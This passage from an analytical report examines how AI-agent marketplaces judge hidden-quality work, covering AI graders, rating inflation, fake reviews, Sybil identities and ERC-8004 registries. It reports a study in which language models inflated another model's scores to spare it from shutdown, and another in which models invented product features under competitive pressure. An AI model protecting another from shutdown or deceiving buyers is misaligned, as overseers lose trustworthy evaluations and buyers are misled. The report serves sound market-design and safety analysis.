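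Even an honest choice of grader affects the outcome. In the same discussion of the draft by Crapis and colleagues, a developer of verification software reported that Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek Chat agreed on 49 of 50 clear cases but only 40 of 50 borderline ones. Claude was the most lenient. The developer admitted that the sample was small and that the team had written the borderline cases. Still, a buyer who picks the model can pick a strict one, though the contractor would prefer a lenient one.

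Payment adds another bias. The sample code for ERC-8183 pays the evaluator only for approvals. If the fee is $5 and 30 percent of deliveries are bad, an evaluator that judges perfectly earns an average of $3.50 a job, while one that approves everything earns $5. The buyer or the platform should set aside the fee when the job starts and pay it for any verdict that arrives on time. A fixed fee still gives the evaluator no reason to read carefully, so evaluation is itself a credence good.

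### What may a model decide alone?

A model can both accept and refuse work on its own when it only has to compare a delivery with a known answer or a list of facts, as with planted flaws or questions with an official answer. For other work, the marketplace operator should first test the grader by mixing in deliveries already known to be good or bad. With 100 bad samples, a measured d of 0.97 is uncertain by about 0.03 either way. The bad samples should include padded reports, false labels and hidden instructions, because a grader that catches honest mistakes may miss these.

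If the measured rates satisfy the condition, a model can accept small jobs alone, but its refusals should get a second check when the job's price justifies it. In the market where 90 of 100 deliveries are good, the legal grader refuses 23 of the 100. If a person charges $30 to check each refusal, the average cost is about $7 per job, which is reasonable for a $100 job but more than the full price of a $5 one. For very cheap jobs, the contractor should instead be able to correct and resubmit the work, but only once or twice.

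Neither party should choose the grader alone, and the grader should run on a different model family from the contractor's if the buyer can verify which families are used. The contractor should know the criteria in advance but not the exact model or prompt, because hiding those makes it harder to rehearse against the grader. The platform can commit to the model and prompt in advance with a fingerprint, as it can with hidden tests.

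A model should not be the only judge of work that even experts have trouble judging, or of expensive work where a rare flaw matters more than everything else. For the web shop, a model can reliably check whether the report mentions the planted flaw. It can also point out that the report never discusses refunds or stored card numbers, which would be a good reason to withhold payment until the contractor explains. But if the model finds nothing wrong with the payment code, the owner has only a second opinion of unknown quality and should not release a large payment based on it.

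## Why ratings rise until they say little

The owner of the web shop cannot judge a security report but can look up how earlier buyers rated the reviewer. If those buyers noticed and reported careless work, the reviewer would lose later jobs. The future earnings at risk are R in the condition for careful work, (d − f)(P + S + R) ≥ c. Ratings create this risk only if they separate good contractors from bad ones, and on many platforms nearly everyone has a near-perfect score. When Nosko and Tadelis studied eBay in 2015, the median seller had 100 percent positive ratings, and a seller with 98.2 percent ranked below about 90 percent of the others.

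### Nine years of rising stars

*Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) reports that ratings rose over time in five online marketplaces. The paper uses detailed records from one of them, a large, unnamed freelance site. Buyers and freelancers there have 14 days after a job ends to rate each other, and neither sees the other's rating before giving their own. The average rating from buyers rose from 3.74 stars at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, with almost half of the rise in the first year. The share of jobs with a perfect score went from 33 to 85 percent.

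Part of the rise could reflect greater buyer satisfaction, since the site may have improved its search tools or weak freelancers may have left. Reputation inflation is the part of the rise that happens without a matching rise in satisfaction. To measure it, Filippas and colleagues needed a second indicator of satisfaction that buyers had less reason to exaggerate.

In April 2013 the site began asking buyers whether they would hire the freelancer again, and promised to keep the answers private. About 15 percent answered "probably not" or "definitely not", while fewer than 4 percent gave three stars or less in their public ratings. Of the buyers who answered "definitely not", 28 percent still gave at least four stars. The site later moved to a private scale from 0 to 10. Over the next nine months the private scores fell, while the public scores for the same jobs rose.

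The written reviews cover the whole period. Filippas and colleagues trained a program on 1,492 reviews from the earliest months to predict the number of stars from the words. They then ran it on later reviews. By early 2016 the words predicted an average of 4.25 stars, and buyers were giving 4.86. Since the average had started at 3.96, about two thirds of the rise had no counterpart in what buyers wrote. Two other methods gave somewhat lower figures:

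| Method | Share of the rise due to lower standards |
|---|---|
| Program trained on the earliest reviews | 67.7% |
| Program trained on a larger, later sample | 56.6% |
| Stars given with identical sentences in 2008 and 2015 | 52.3% |

The third method needs no program. Buyers who called the work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. Filippas and colleagues collected 7,300 such pairs of sentences.

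A 2017 version of the paper attributed at least 35 to 45 percent of the rise to lower standards, while the published article attributes "much of" it to them. Praise can inflate too, which would make all these figures too low. One buyer described a job as "the most impressive piece of coding in the history of software development". Ratings rose in the same way among first-time and experienced buyers, and for cheap and expensive jobs, so a change in who used the site does not explain the rise.

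### A model of the generous rater

Filippas and colleagues explain the rise with a small model. A bad rating harms the contractor, and some of that harm comes back to the buyer who gave it. The buyer may feel guilty, receive angry messages, or find that other contractors avoid a strict rater.

Suppose a successful job is worth $100 to the buyer and a failed job is worth nothing. Half of contractors are strong and succeed 80 percent of the time, and the other half are weak and succeed 20 percent of the time. Filippas and colleagues use these rates in their illustration. The next buyer sees only the contractor's latest rating and pays what the work is worth on average, given that rating. Successful jobs always get a good rating. After a failed job, a share p of buyers gives an honest bad rating and the rest give a good one.

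The contractor's loss from a bad rating is then

**L = 100 × θ(1 − θ)(q₁ − q₂)² / (k − pk²)**

where θ is the share of strong contractors, q₁ and q₂ are the success rates of strong and weak ones, and k is the chance that a random job fails, here one half.

| Unhappy buyers who rate honestly (p) | Jobs with a good rating | Price after a good rating | Price after a bad rating | Loss (L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
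| 100% | 50% | $68 | $32 | $36 |
| 50% | 75% | $56 | $32 | $24 |
| 0% | 100% | $50 | $32 | $18 |

After a failed job, a buyer weighs the satisfaction of rating honestly, b, against the contractor's loss from a bad rating, L, of which the buyer feels a share g. The buyer is honest only if b > gL. Suppose b is $10 for everyone and g is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across buyers. If all buyers start out honest, L is $36, so those with g above 0.28 would rather give a good rating. As they switch, a good rating becomes weaker evidence that a job succeeded, L falls, and the market settles where 43 percent of unhappy buyers are honest. By then 78 percent of jobs get a good rating, although half of all jobs fail. The contractor's average loss in later pay from a failed job has dropped from $36 to $10, because bad ratings are rarer and each one does less damage.

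That last step fits poorly with Filippas and colleagues' verbal explanation that inflation feeds on itself. They argue that once everybody has five stars, a four-star rating hurts more, so raters become still more reluctant to give one. In the basic model a bad rating hurts less as ratings inflate, so the researchers add a version in which some weak contractors produce disasters that buyers always report. Suppose a tenth of weak contractors' jobs are disasters that cost the buyer $100. The loss from a bad rating falls from $42 to about $31 when half of the other unhappy buyers hide their opinion, then climbs back to $37 when all of them do, since only disasters now earn a bad rating. Inflation can therefore feed on itself, but in this example it does so only after many unhappy buyers are already hiding their opinions.

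### When private scores became public

In March 2015 the site began showing each freelancer's average private score on their profile, which gave Filippas and colleagues a test of the model. To protect buyers, the site updated the average only after five new scores, so a freelancer could not tell who had given which.

The private scores started rising at once, while the tone of the written reviews hardly changed. In Filippas and colleagues' preferred estimate, the gap between the two jumped by 0.07 points on the ten-point scale and then widened by 0.011 points a month. They calculate that at that pace the average private score would reach the maximum in about seven years, though public ratings rose more slowly as they neared the top, and private ones might too.

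Freelancers could not retaliate against a buyer they could not identify, so the researchers conclude that many buyers did not want to damage a freelancer's prospects. They acknowledge another possible explanation, which is that freelancers started telling buyers how much the private score mattered. In a survey by the site, 20 percent of buyers said they had felt pressure to leave a better public rating.

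### Retaliation, silence and good manners

Retaliation matters more where one side can see the other's rating before giving its own. A buyer who expects a bad rating in return for giving one has reason to keep quiet. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2013) studied this reciprocity in *Engineering Trust*. eBay also once let both sides withdraw their ratings by agreement, which gave sellers another reason to retaliate, because a seller who had given the buyer a bad rating could offer to withdraw it if the buyer did the same.

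Platforms have two remedies for retaliation. One is to stop sellers from answering a bad rating with one of their own. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), whose work Filippas and colleagues summarise, found that ratings became more informative and buyers more satisfied after eBay did this. The other is to reveal both ratings at the same time. Airbnb introduced this, but it lowered the share of five-star reviews by only a little over 1 percent. The freelance site in *Reputation Inflation* had simultaneous reveal from the beginning, and its ratings still inflated.

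Unhappy buyers may also leave no rating. Nosko and Tadelis treated this silence as information about the seller. Suppose happy buyers leave a rating 80 percent of the time and unhappy ones never do. Two contractors have each done 100 jobs. One has 72 ratings and the other has 40, all perfect, so both have a score of 100 percent. Dividing by all jobs instead of rated ones gives scores of 72 and 40 percent, and implies that 90 of the first contractor's buyers were happy but only 50 of the second's. The method needs a good estimate of how often happy buyers stay silent, which could vary a lot between a buyer with one job and a company with hundreds. It would also give contractors a reason to pester buyers for ratings.

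None of this helps when the buyer cannot judge the work. The freelance site asks buyers to score six points. Skills and quality of work count 20 percent each, while availability, keeping to schedule, communication and cooperation count 15 percent each. So 60 percent of the score concerns things that a polite and punctual contractor can get right without doing the work properly. The owner of the web shop could honestly give full marks on those four points and three out of five on the two that the owner cannot judge, and the reviewer who only ran a free scanner would get 4.2 stars. Ten more ratings from buyers in the same position would add no information about the hidden part of the job, because d and f are equal there.

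### What inflated ratings are still worth

Buyers still pay for a good record. In *Bidding for Reputation*, Cui (2025) analysed 2.7 million bids for 83,210 programming jobs on Freelancer.com in the second half of 2018. About 80 percent of the ratings were five stars, so Cui counted five stars as a good review and anything less as a bad one. Buyers were willing to pay wages 22 to 24 percentage points higher for a freelancer with five good reviews than for one with none. Cui attributes about half of this premium to the higher quality buyers expected and the rest to skills freelancers gain with experience.

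Newcomers therefore bid low to get their first reviews and raise their prices afterwards. Cui estimated that if freelancers cared only about the pay for the current job, only about a quarter as many jobs would find a contractor. Looking ahead to later jobs also raises the number of reviewed freelancers by 52 percent. Even so, newcomers invest too little in getting reviews, because about 65 percent of the value of a typical first review goes to future buyers. In Cui's model, a 30 percent subsidy for hiring unreviewed freelancers would raise the total gains from trade by 22 percent. A 20 percent subsidy would earn the platform the most and achieve four fifths of that gain.

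A five-star average here mostly shows that the contractor has done some jobs and that few went obviously wrong. That is useful to a buyer choosing among strangers, whether people or agents. But a contractor with thirty perfect reviews may have been careless in ways that buyers don't notice.

Platforms have tried to get more information from the same buyers by combining several signals. Upwork's Job Success Score, a percentage on a freelancer's profile, draws on public and private feedback and on signs such as repeat contracts. Upwork does not publish the full formula, which makes the score harder to game but also harder for a freelancer to challenge. *Reputation Inflation* gives the closest evidence on how well such scores hold up. It reports that private feedback began to inflate as soon as a 2015 change made it count toward freelancers' scores. Repeat contracts should inflate less, because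 a buyer who rehires someone out of politeness has to pay for the work.

### Would agents inflate ratings too?

The model can apply even if an agent buyer feels no embarrassment, because it requires only that a buyer loses more by giving a bad rating than it gains by being honest. That gain could be close to zero for an agent instructed to get work done cheaply, since an honest rating helps other buyers, who are strangers and perhaps competitors. Filippas and colleagues note that if buyers care only about themselves, probably none of them will report bad work.

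Rating strictly could easily cost a buyer money, because an agent contractor can look up all of the buyer's past ratings in seconds and add a few dollars to its bid. Few freelancers have time for that. Repeat trade also discourages low ratings, and in the simulated market described earlier, Liu and colleagues found that agents formed lasting two-way trading pairs far more often than chance would produce. Training may matter as well. *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026) describes a study in which language models, without being told to, inflated another model's scores when a low score would have led to that model's shutdown.

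Agents' ratings can be informative when the agents have nothing to lose by being frank. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), 12 agents set tasks, solved them and graded one another. The grades closely tracked accuracy on tests of factual questions and school mathematics, and on the factual questions they tracked it better than the agents' self-grades did. But the grades also depended on whether the grader could see whose answer it was, the order of the answers, and how strict the grader was. Low grades had no consequences for contractors in this study, so its grades are closer to the private feedback of 2014 than to public ratings.

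Ratings also fail if buyers ignore them. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, repeated the laboratory market of Dulleck and colleagues with copies of GPT-5.1 in every role. In half of the 16-round markets, buyers could recognise the sellers they had dealt with before, although they saw no public ratings. The effect depended on what the sellers' instructions were:

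| Sellers' instructions | Buyers' total income, sellers anonymous | Buyers' total income, sellers recognisable |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise own payoff | $160 | $55 |
| No stated goal | $103 | $184 |

Four buyers who stayed out of the market for all 16 rounds would have earned $102 together. When sellers maximised their own payoff and buyers could recognise them, the buyers earned only about half that but kept buying, because they looked at the price and not at who had cheated them. Telling sellers to care about fairness or the total payoff improved honesty far more than letting buyers recognise sellers did. GPT-5.1 is about a year old, and newer models may learn faster from being cheated. A principal could also avoid the problem with a fixed rule, such as never rehiring a contractor after two failed jobs.

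On the seller's side, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, tested a reputation score that works without stars. In their simulated market, language models write product listings and compete for customers. Even with instructions to be honest, the models invented product features in 63 to 80 percent of listings under competitive pressure. The platform cannot check the claims and sees only complaints, some of them mistaken. Its penalty to a seller's reputation each round is

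**c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)**

where D is the share of buyers who complain, r is the seller's current reputation between 0 and 1, and c sets the overall strength. Complaints below the threshold τ cost nothing, which protects honest sellers from mistaken ones. The term with λ makes the same excess of complaints more expensive for a trusted seller, because buyers check trusted sellers less and so complain less often when cheated. With the values from the simulation, τ of about 0.075 and λ of about 3.6, a seller whom 10 percent of buyers complain about loses 4.6 times as much reputation at the top of the scale as at the bottom.

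Of the policies that Yang and colleagues compared, this rule gave the best combined results for buyers and honest sellers on all four models they tested. Stating the rule made sellers more honest only when they also received a short prompt, after each fall in their score, to reconsider what might have caused it. In a real marketplace, the contractor's principal decides whether its agent gets such a prompt, though a principal that is losing sales would have a reason to add one. The platform sets the threshold from the complaint rates of the best-behaved sellers, so if most sellers cheat, the platform may forgive them all.

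### Ratings on an open ledger

Agent marketplaces already collect ratings on a large scale. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for blockchain registries where agents can register an identity and others can leave feedback about them. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers all the ERC-8004 feedback on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026, more than 150,000 records. Each rater is a blockchain address, which a person, an agent or a simple script may control.

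Scores cluster near the top of the range, as they do on human platforms. Ethereum has a large spike at 100, and most scores on BNB Smart Chain fall between 70 and 80. Because these registries are only a few months old, raters may have scored high from the start rather than relaxed their standards over time.

A more basic problem is that the numbers don't share a scale. The standard lets raters enter almost any number and attach any label, so some records hold ratings out of 5, some hold ratings out of 100, and others hold yes-or-no answers. Even under the single label "review", half the scores on Ethereum are 4 or lower and some reach 100. On Base, the third blockchain, 764 records exceed 100, and most of these are revenue figures. An agent that averages all of a contractor's records may therefore mix revenue figures with ratings. *AgentValve* (2026) also reports that more than 98 percent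 of the records lack a declared proof of payment or a link to a task, so reviews could be invented.

ERC-8004 publicly and permanently stores the rater's address with every score, so a contractor can see who rated it badly. Simultaneous reveal and batched scores were meant to prevent this.

### A record of outcomes

Star ratings should not carry over to agent markets. They began to lose their meaning even among people who had some wish to be honest, and a cost-cutting agent may have none. A better score would use escrow records, which show whether the buyer accepted a job at the first attempt, whether it ended in a refund or a lost dispute, and whether it arrived late. The score can include every job, so bad work counts even when the buyer leaves no review. Being generous would also cost buyers money, because they pay for any bad work they accept, whereas an extra star is free.

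Buyers who refuse good work to get their money back would distort this record, so it should count a refusal only if the contractor concedes or loses the dispute. Jobs should count in proportion to their price, as they do on the site that Filippas and colleagues studied. That site also features the last six months more prominently than the whole career. A few weeks would make more sense for an agent, because its principal can replace its model overnight, and the record should start a new line whenever the principal declares a change of model.

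Buyer ratings can remain as a small supplement. A private yes-or-no question, such as whether the files matched the description, is better than five stars because software can answer it by a fixed rule and the scale cannot drift. The platform should publish the answers in batches so that contractors cannot single out strict buyers. It could also pay buyers a little for answers that later checks confirm, which raises b in the model.

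For the security review, even this record would show only that the reviewer delivers on time and rarely has to give refunds. The web shop's owner needs to know whether the reviewer reads payment code. Earlier buyers can provide that information by planting flaws in their own code, if the platform publishes how many the reviewer finds.

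## Fake reviews and disposable identities

Inflated ratings come from real buyers who are too kind. Other ratings come from people with something to gain, and some contractors can abandon a bad record whenever they like. Four kinds of abuse need separate treatment because different people profit from them:

- With bought praise, a seller pays strangers for good reviews.
- With planted criticism, a competitor posts bad reviews to take business from a rival, or a customer posts one and demands money to remove it, which is review blackmail.
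- With self-dealing, one owner runs several accounts that pose as independent, called Sybil identities, and uses them to praise each other.
- With whitewashing, a contractor with a bad record drops the account and returns under a new name.

In the condition for careful work, (d − f)(P + S + R) ≥ c, false reviews weaken the link between work quality and future earnings, R. Whitewashing limits R, because a contractor cannot lose more from a bad record than it would cost to replace that record.

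### Bought praise

He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, studied Amazon sellers who recruit reviewers in private Facebook groups. The reviewer buys the product, gives it five stars and gets the money back. In 2020 the researchers found about 23 such groups on an average day, with some 16,000 members each, and sellers posted 568 review requests a day in each group. With the help of research assistants, they identified about 1,500 products whose sellers were buying reviews and tracked the products' ratings and sales.

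Most of the sellers were recruiting reviewers for products that were already on the market and well rated. The products averaged 4.4 stars when recruiting began, and only 94 of them were less than a month old. After recruiting started, the weekly average rating rose from 4.3 to 4.5, the number of new reviews nearly doubled, and sales went from about 16 to 20 units a week. Some of those extra sales were the reviewers' own purchases, but He and colleagues used a temporary change in how Amazon deleted reviews during the study to show that fake reviews had a large effect on sales.

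The gains from fake reviews faded soon after sellers stopped buying them. Average ratings ended up lower than before the campaign, and the share of one-star reviews rose by about 70 percent. Among products that had been on sale for less than 60 days, more than a fifth of ratings were one star two months later. This result counts against the suggestion by some economists that good new products might use fake reviews as advertising. Amazon deleted about 43 percent of the reviews on these products, compared with 23 percent on similar ones, but the median deletion came 53 days after the review, and the median campaign lasted six days.

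Angry customers eventually corrected the ratings because they could tell that the product was bad. A buyer notices a leaking humidifier within days but may never discover that a security review was careless, so bought praise for that reviewer would not be followed by a wave of one-star ratings.

### Planted criticism and blackmail

A bad review hurts a seller with few ratings the most. A single one-star rating lowers a perfect average to 4.2 if the seller has four earlier ratings, but only to 4.96 if the seller has 99. In *Improving Dispute Resolution in Two-Sided Platforms*, Papanastasiou, Yang and Zhang built a mathematical model of a customer who buys a product, posts a bad review and asks for a ransom. If the platform does nothing, such customers can cut the seller's profit considerably, especially when other buyers are very uncertain about the product's quality.

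The usual remedy is to let the seller report the review and have the platform decide. In the model, this works only if the platform is very quick and highly accurate. If the decision takes a month, the seller loses a month of sales and may prefer to pay the blackmailer. Papanastasiou and colleagues found that it works much better to let sellers remove reviews themselves and punish those who abuse the right. The blackmailer's threat then carries little weight, and the platform can take longer to decide.

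The penalty for wrongfully removing a review has to be large enough to protect honest critics. Suppose an honest bad review would cost a seller $200, and the platform catches half of all wrongful removals and restores the review. A seller who removes it saves $200 half the time and pays the penalty the other half, so the penalty must be more than $200 to deter removal. The platform also has to recognise an honest review when it investigates. That is hard for credence goods, because the dispute is over work that neither the buyer nor the platform can judge.

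### The American rule

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has had a rule against fake reviews in force since October 2024. It bans writing fake reviews, paying for positive ones and suppressing negative ones, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule*. Crowell & Moring's *Keeping it Real* (2025) gives the maximum penalty as $53,088 per violation. That penalty would deter a seller who gains $50 from a fake review if the chance of paying it were above about one in a thousand.

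Enforcement began slowly. In December 2025 the FTC sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies. DLA Piper (2025) reported that the FTC had until then alleged a breach of the rule in only one case, against Growth Cave, which sold business opportunities. The charges included testimonials from people who had not disclosed that they worked for the company. In May 2026 the FTC and the Justice Department sued Premium Home Service and asked for civil penalties. A seller's risk still looks small compared with the number of requests for fake reviews, which He and colleagues' figures imply was roughly 13,000 a day on Facebook alone in 2020.

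The FTC has also become more lenient towards companies whose tools can write fake reviews. In 2024 it banned Rytr, an AI writing service, from offering a review generator. It later set the order aside, concluding that the complaint had not met the legal requirements and that the order burdened AI innovation, according to Mondaq. Regulators can still pursue sellers who use fake reviews, but they can fine only the sellers they can find, so the rule does little to deter those whose accounts can't be traced to a person.

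### What a free name costs everyone else

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied what happens when people can change their names for free. In their model, players meet in random pairs and choose to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each earns 1. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 2 and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. Everyone can look up what each name has done before. In every round, a share α of the players leaves for good and newcomers replace them.

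When players must keep the same name, they can punish anyone who cheated in the previous round, and almost everybody cooperates. If they can change names freely, a cheat can return as a newcomer and escape punishment. Players could trust newcomers only when nobody cheated in the last round, but in a large population somebody nearly always has, if only by mistake, so newcomers would almost never be trusted.

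Treating newcomers worse discourages people from cheating and then taking a new name. Veterans sometimes cheat newcomers, who put up with it because they will be veterans later, and anyone who cheats and takes a new name has to go through this again. If players stay for ten rounds on average (α = 0.1), veterans have to cheat newcomers in about 58 percent of their meetings. The whole group loses α/(2 − α), or about 5 percent, of what full cooperation would earn. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other arrangement does significantly better in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes. Honest newcomers bear most of the loss. On eBay, new sellers accepted lower prices, and among people who traded game cards online, the newcomer had to send the cards first.

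An entry fee makes the dues explicit, and the security review example shows how large the fee must be. With the same price and costs as before, a careful reviewer earns $20 and a careless one $50, so cheating earns an extra $30. Assume the buyer pays before any complaint appears, so the contractor risks only its record. Bad work damages the record with probability d, and good work does so with probability f = 0.1. A contractor with a damaged record buys a new name for a fee F. Cheating is then no longer profitable when (d − f)F ≥ 30.

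| Chance that bad work damages the record (d) | Fee needed | Careful contractor's average spending on new names, per job | Profit left per job | Jobs needed to earn back the first fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $37.50 | $3.75 | $16.25 | 3 |
| 0.5 | $75 | $7.50 | $12.50 | 6 |
| 0.3 | $150 | $15 | $5 | 30 |
| 0.2 | $300 | $30 | −$10 | never |

When buyers recognise bad work fairly well, a modest fee is enough to deter cheats, although it keeps out anyone who wants to do only a job or two. When buyers seldom recognise it, a fee that deters cheats also drives out every careful contractor at this price. The fee would also have to grow with the job. Cheating on a $10,000 review in the same proportions gains $3,000, so a $75 fee for a new name would not deter it. Friedman and Resnick point to a similar problem with wealth, since a fee that deters rich players can exclude poor ones.

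They prefer identifiers that each person can obtain only once in each marketplace. An intermediary checks who the applicant is, then signs a new name without seeing it, like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. The person stays anonymous but cannot get a second name, and other players distrust anyone without a signed name. This spares newcomers both dues and fees, but it needs an intermediary that can reliably tell one person from another.

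### Applications that cost nothing to write

A newcomer without a record can still try to impress a buyer with a good application. This worked on Freelancer.com as long as good applications took effort to write. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used a language model to measure how closely each proposal for a coding job matched the job posting. Before ChatGPT and similar tools became common, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored raised the chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. Buyers had good reason to value tailoring, because freelancers who put more effort into their proposals wrote more tailored ones and were more likely to finish the job.

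After AI writing tools spread, buyers paid much less attention to how well a proposal was tailored to the job, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the job would succeed. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same tool and found that freelancers with access to it wrote more closely tailored letters and heard back from buyers more often. Weaker writers' letters improved the most, which helped those writers but made letters less useful for telling freelancers apart.

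Galdin and Silbert then simulated the older market without any written applications. Freelancers in the top fifth by ability won 19 percent fewer jobs, and those in the bottom fifth won 14 percent more. More able freelancers tended to have higher costs, so they lost jobs when buyers could compare little besides price. Wages fell by 5 percent, but buyers as a group were about as well off because they paid less for weaker work. The simulation assumes that applications lose all their value, so its results are probably at the upper end of the possible effect.

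Their estimates also suggest that star ratings could not fill the gap. Freelancers' reputations and other visible traits explained only about 3 percent of the differences in their ability. Buyers who hire AI agents will face this problem from the start, since every agent can write a tailored bid in seconds.

### One owner with many names, one name with many workers

A freelancer who opens a new account has to build up a portfolio and a client list again. An agent's principal can run the same program under a new name within minutes and lose only the old record. Copies of an agent can also work at the same time, which makes a good record more valuable and so more tempting to fake. In the simulated marketplace of Chiu and colleagues, agents with top reputations won a disproportionate share of the work when they could take many jobs at once. The Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from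 0 to 1, was 0.70 with a single type of job. It fell to 0.24 with 64 types and a separate reputation for each, because different agents could lead in different kinds of work.

The opposite problem is a name that stays the same while the worker behind it changes. A principal can swap the model, pass the job to a subcontractor with no record, or sell the name. Friedman and Resnick mention research by Tadelis on the sale of names. The chance to sell a good name gives a contractor a reason to keep working carefully until the end, but the buyer may not be as good.

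### Identity and feedback under ERC-8004

De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed the standard behind the feedback records in the previous section, and it went live on Ethereum in January 2026. It has three parts, each a public list kept by a smart contract:

- The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes its services. The owner can change the file and transfer the number to somebody else.
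- In the reputation registry, only the person who left an entry can withdraw it.
- The validation registry is meant to hold the results of independent checks of an agent's work. Xiong and colleagues found none in operation on the three blockchains they studied, up to 13 May 2026.

A critic in the forum discussion of *ERC-8004* objected that an agent sold in this way is not guaranteed to produce the same results for its new owner. The rule on withdrawing feedback also helps blackmailers, because only the person who left the feedback can remove it. The contractor can only post a reply.

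An earlier draft on Ethereum's *ERC-8004* page required an agent to authorise a buyer before the buyer could rate it. This would have blocked fake complaints from strangers, but it would also have let contractors choose their own reviewers, and the draft stated that Sybil attacks were still possible. In the version now running, anyone can rate an agent except its registered owner and operators. The contract identifies them only by their blockchain addresses, so an owner can rate their own agent from a new address, which costs almost nothing to create.

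Xiong and colleagues measured the results on all three blockchains. They flagged reviewers as possible Sybil identities when their first funds came from the same account.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
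| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left without them | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of lifting an agent's score above 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most registrations are therefore names without a working agent behind them. *AgentValve* counts more than 550,000 registered identities by October 2026, but that number is a poor measure of how many agents are for hire. Some bulk registration is harmless. Nookplot, a platform on Base, registered nearly 7,000 identities and transferred almost all of them to different addresses.

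The flags are less certain than they look in the table, since an exchange or a platform that pays its users' first fees would leave the same trace. But other evidence also suggests fake reviews. Only 6.2 percent of reviewers on Base had ever sent the kind of stablecoin payment that agents there use to pay each other. One reviewer rated a single agent 1,181 times, and groups of linked reviewers gave long lists of agents the same scores and labels. Among agents with both flagged and unflagged feedback, the flagged entries raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. The lower scores could be planted criticism or automatic ratings that tend to be low.

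Agents have a clear financial incentive to inflate their scores. Among agents on Base whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace, the median agent had received 70 cents, about 259 times the cost of lifting a score above 90. Nobody has shown how much buyers have lost by trusting inflated scores.

### Tying reviews to owners, payments and checks

Xiong and colleagues recommend that the registry accept feedback only with proof of a payment or a completed task. This would stop people from rating agents they never hired, but it would do less against self-dealing, because an owner who hires its own agent gets the money back. On a marketplace with a 10 percent commission, five fake $100 jobs cost $50. The Freelancer.com study in the previous section found that buyers would pay over 20 percent more for a freelancer with five good reviews. At that rate, three real jobs of the same size would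 recover the $50. On a marketplace without a commission, the fake jobs would cost only the transaction fees.

The registry therefore also has to limit each owner's influence. Xiong and colleagues suggest grouping reviewers by the source of their funds or by a verified identity, capping what each group can contribute, and extending the ban on rating one's own agent to everyone in the owner's group. They would also replace the average score with a median, so that a single extreme rating has little effect.

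*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* addresses whitewashing by proposing one main identity for an agent registered on several blockchains. If the agent drops a registration, it loses the praise that came with it but keeps the penalties. This stops an agent from shedding a bad record on one blockchain, though its owner could still start again with a new main identity.

*AgentValve* uses limits on risk instead of scores. Each agent sets how much money it will risk on each agent it knows, and a payment goes through only if a chain of these limits connects the buyer to the contractor. Suppose only two honest agents trust a fraudster, each with $10. The fraudster can create a thousand accounts that trust each other with millions, but honest buyers together can have no more than $20 at risk with all of them. New contractors pay a fee to get their first limit from one of a few trusted founders, an entry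 fee of the kind Friedman and Resnick describe. In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, losses stayed within the limit, and approving a typical payment cost between 4 and 21 cents.

The limit shrinks permanently only when a buyer complains. An owner who is satisfied with a careless security review will say so, which makes the same $10 available to the reviewer again. *AgentValve* therefore protects buyers well from contractors that deliver nothing, but barely protects them from bad work they don't notice.

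*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) comes closer to that problem by proposing a separate record for each type of work, with more weight given to thoroughly checked results. In its example, one agent has completed 500 debugging jobs with a 92 percent success rate, plus ten security jobs that only automatic scanners checked. Another has completed only 50 debugging jobs but 30 security audits, of which experts approved 85 percent. For an audit of a financial program that holds $10 million, a single overall score would favor the first agent, while the proposed system would pick the second.

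The web shop's owner would want to make the same choice. But with only 30 audits, a success rate of 85 percent could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 70 to 95 percent. Chishti and colleagues have not tested the design. They rank kinds of checks by strength but don't yet have a way to measure it, and they warn that agents and checkers could agree on false approvals.

### When would agents' ratings mean something?

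At present, buyers should ignore the scores in open registries. An average of 95 may reflect years of good work or a payment of less than a cent, and an agent reading the score has no simple way to tell which.

A marketplace should first establish who owns each agent, because every other remedy, including capping one owner's influence and stopping whitewashing, depends on knowing which accounts belong together. It should verify the principal behind every agent that sells work or leaves ratings, and can let the principal stay anonymous to everyone else through a once-only identifier. A company can still set up another company, but that costs far more than a new blockchain address. Penalties should count against all of a principal's agents, while praise should stay with the agent that earned it. If 20 agents share the consequences of one proven fraud, R is much larger than if the principal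 could discard the agent responsible.

Next, only paid jobs between unrelated principals should count, with a limit on how much any one buyer can add. These rules would remove most invented feedback, but they would not help an honest buyer judge the work better. Each entry should therefore include how the work was checked, and a buyer should look only at entries for similar work. For the security review, five audits in which the reviewer found planted flaws are better evidence than 500 satisfied customers.

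A new agent will have no such entries, even if its principal is honest. A large entry fee is a poor solution when bad work is seldom detected, as the example above showed. A refundable deposit may be fairer, because a careful newcomer normally gets it back.

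## Deposits, guarantees and challenge periods

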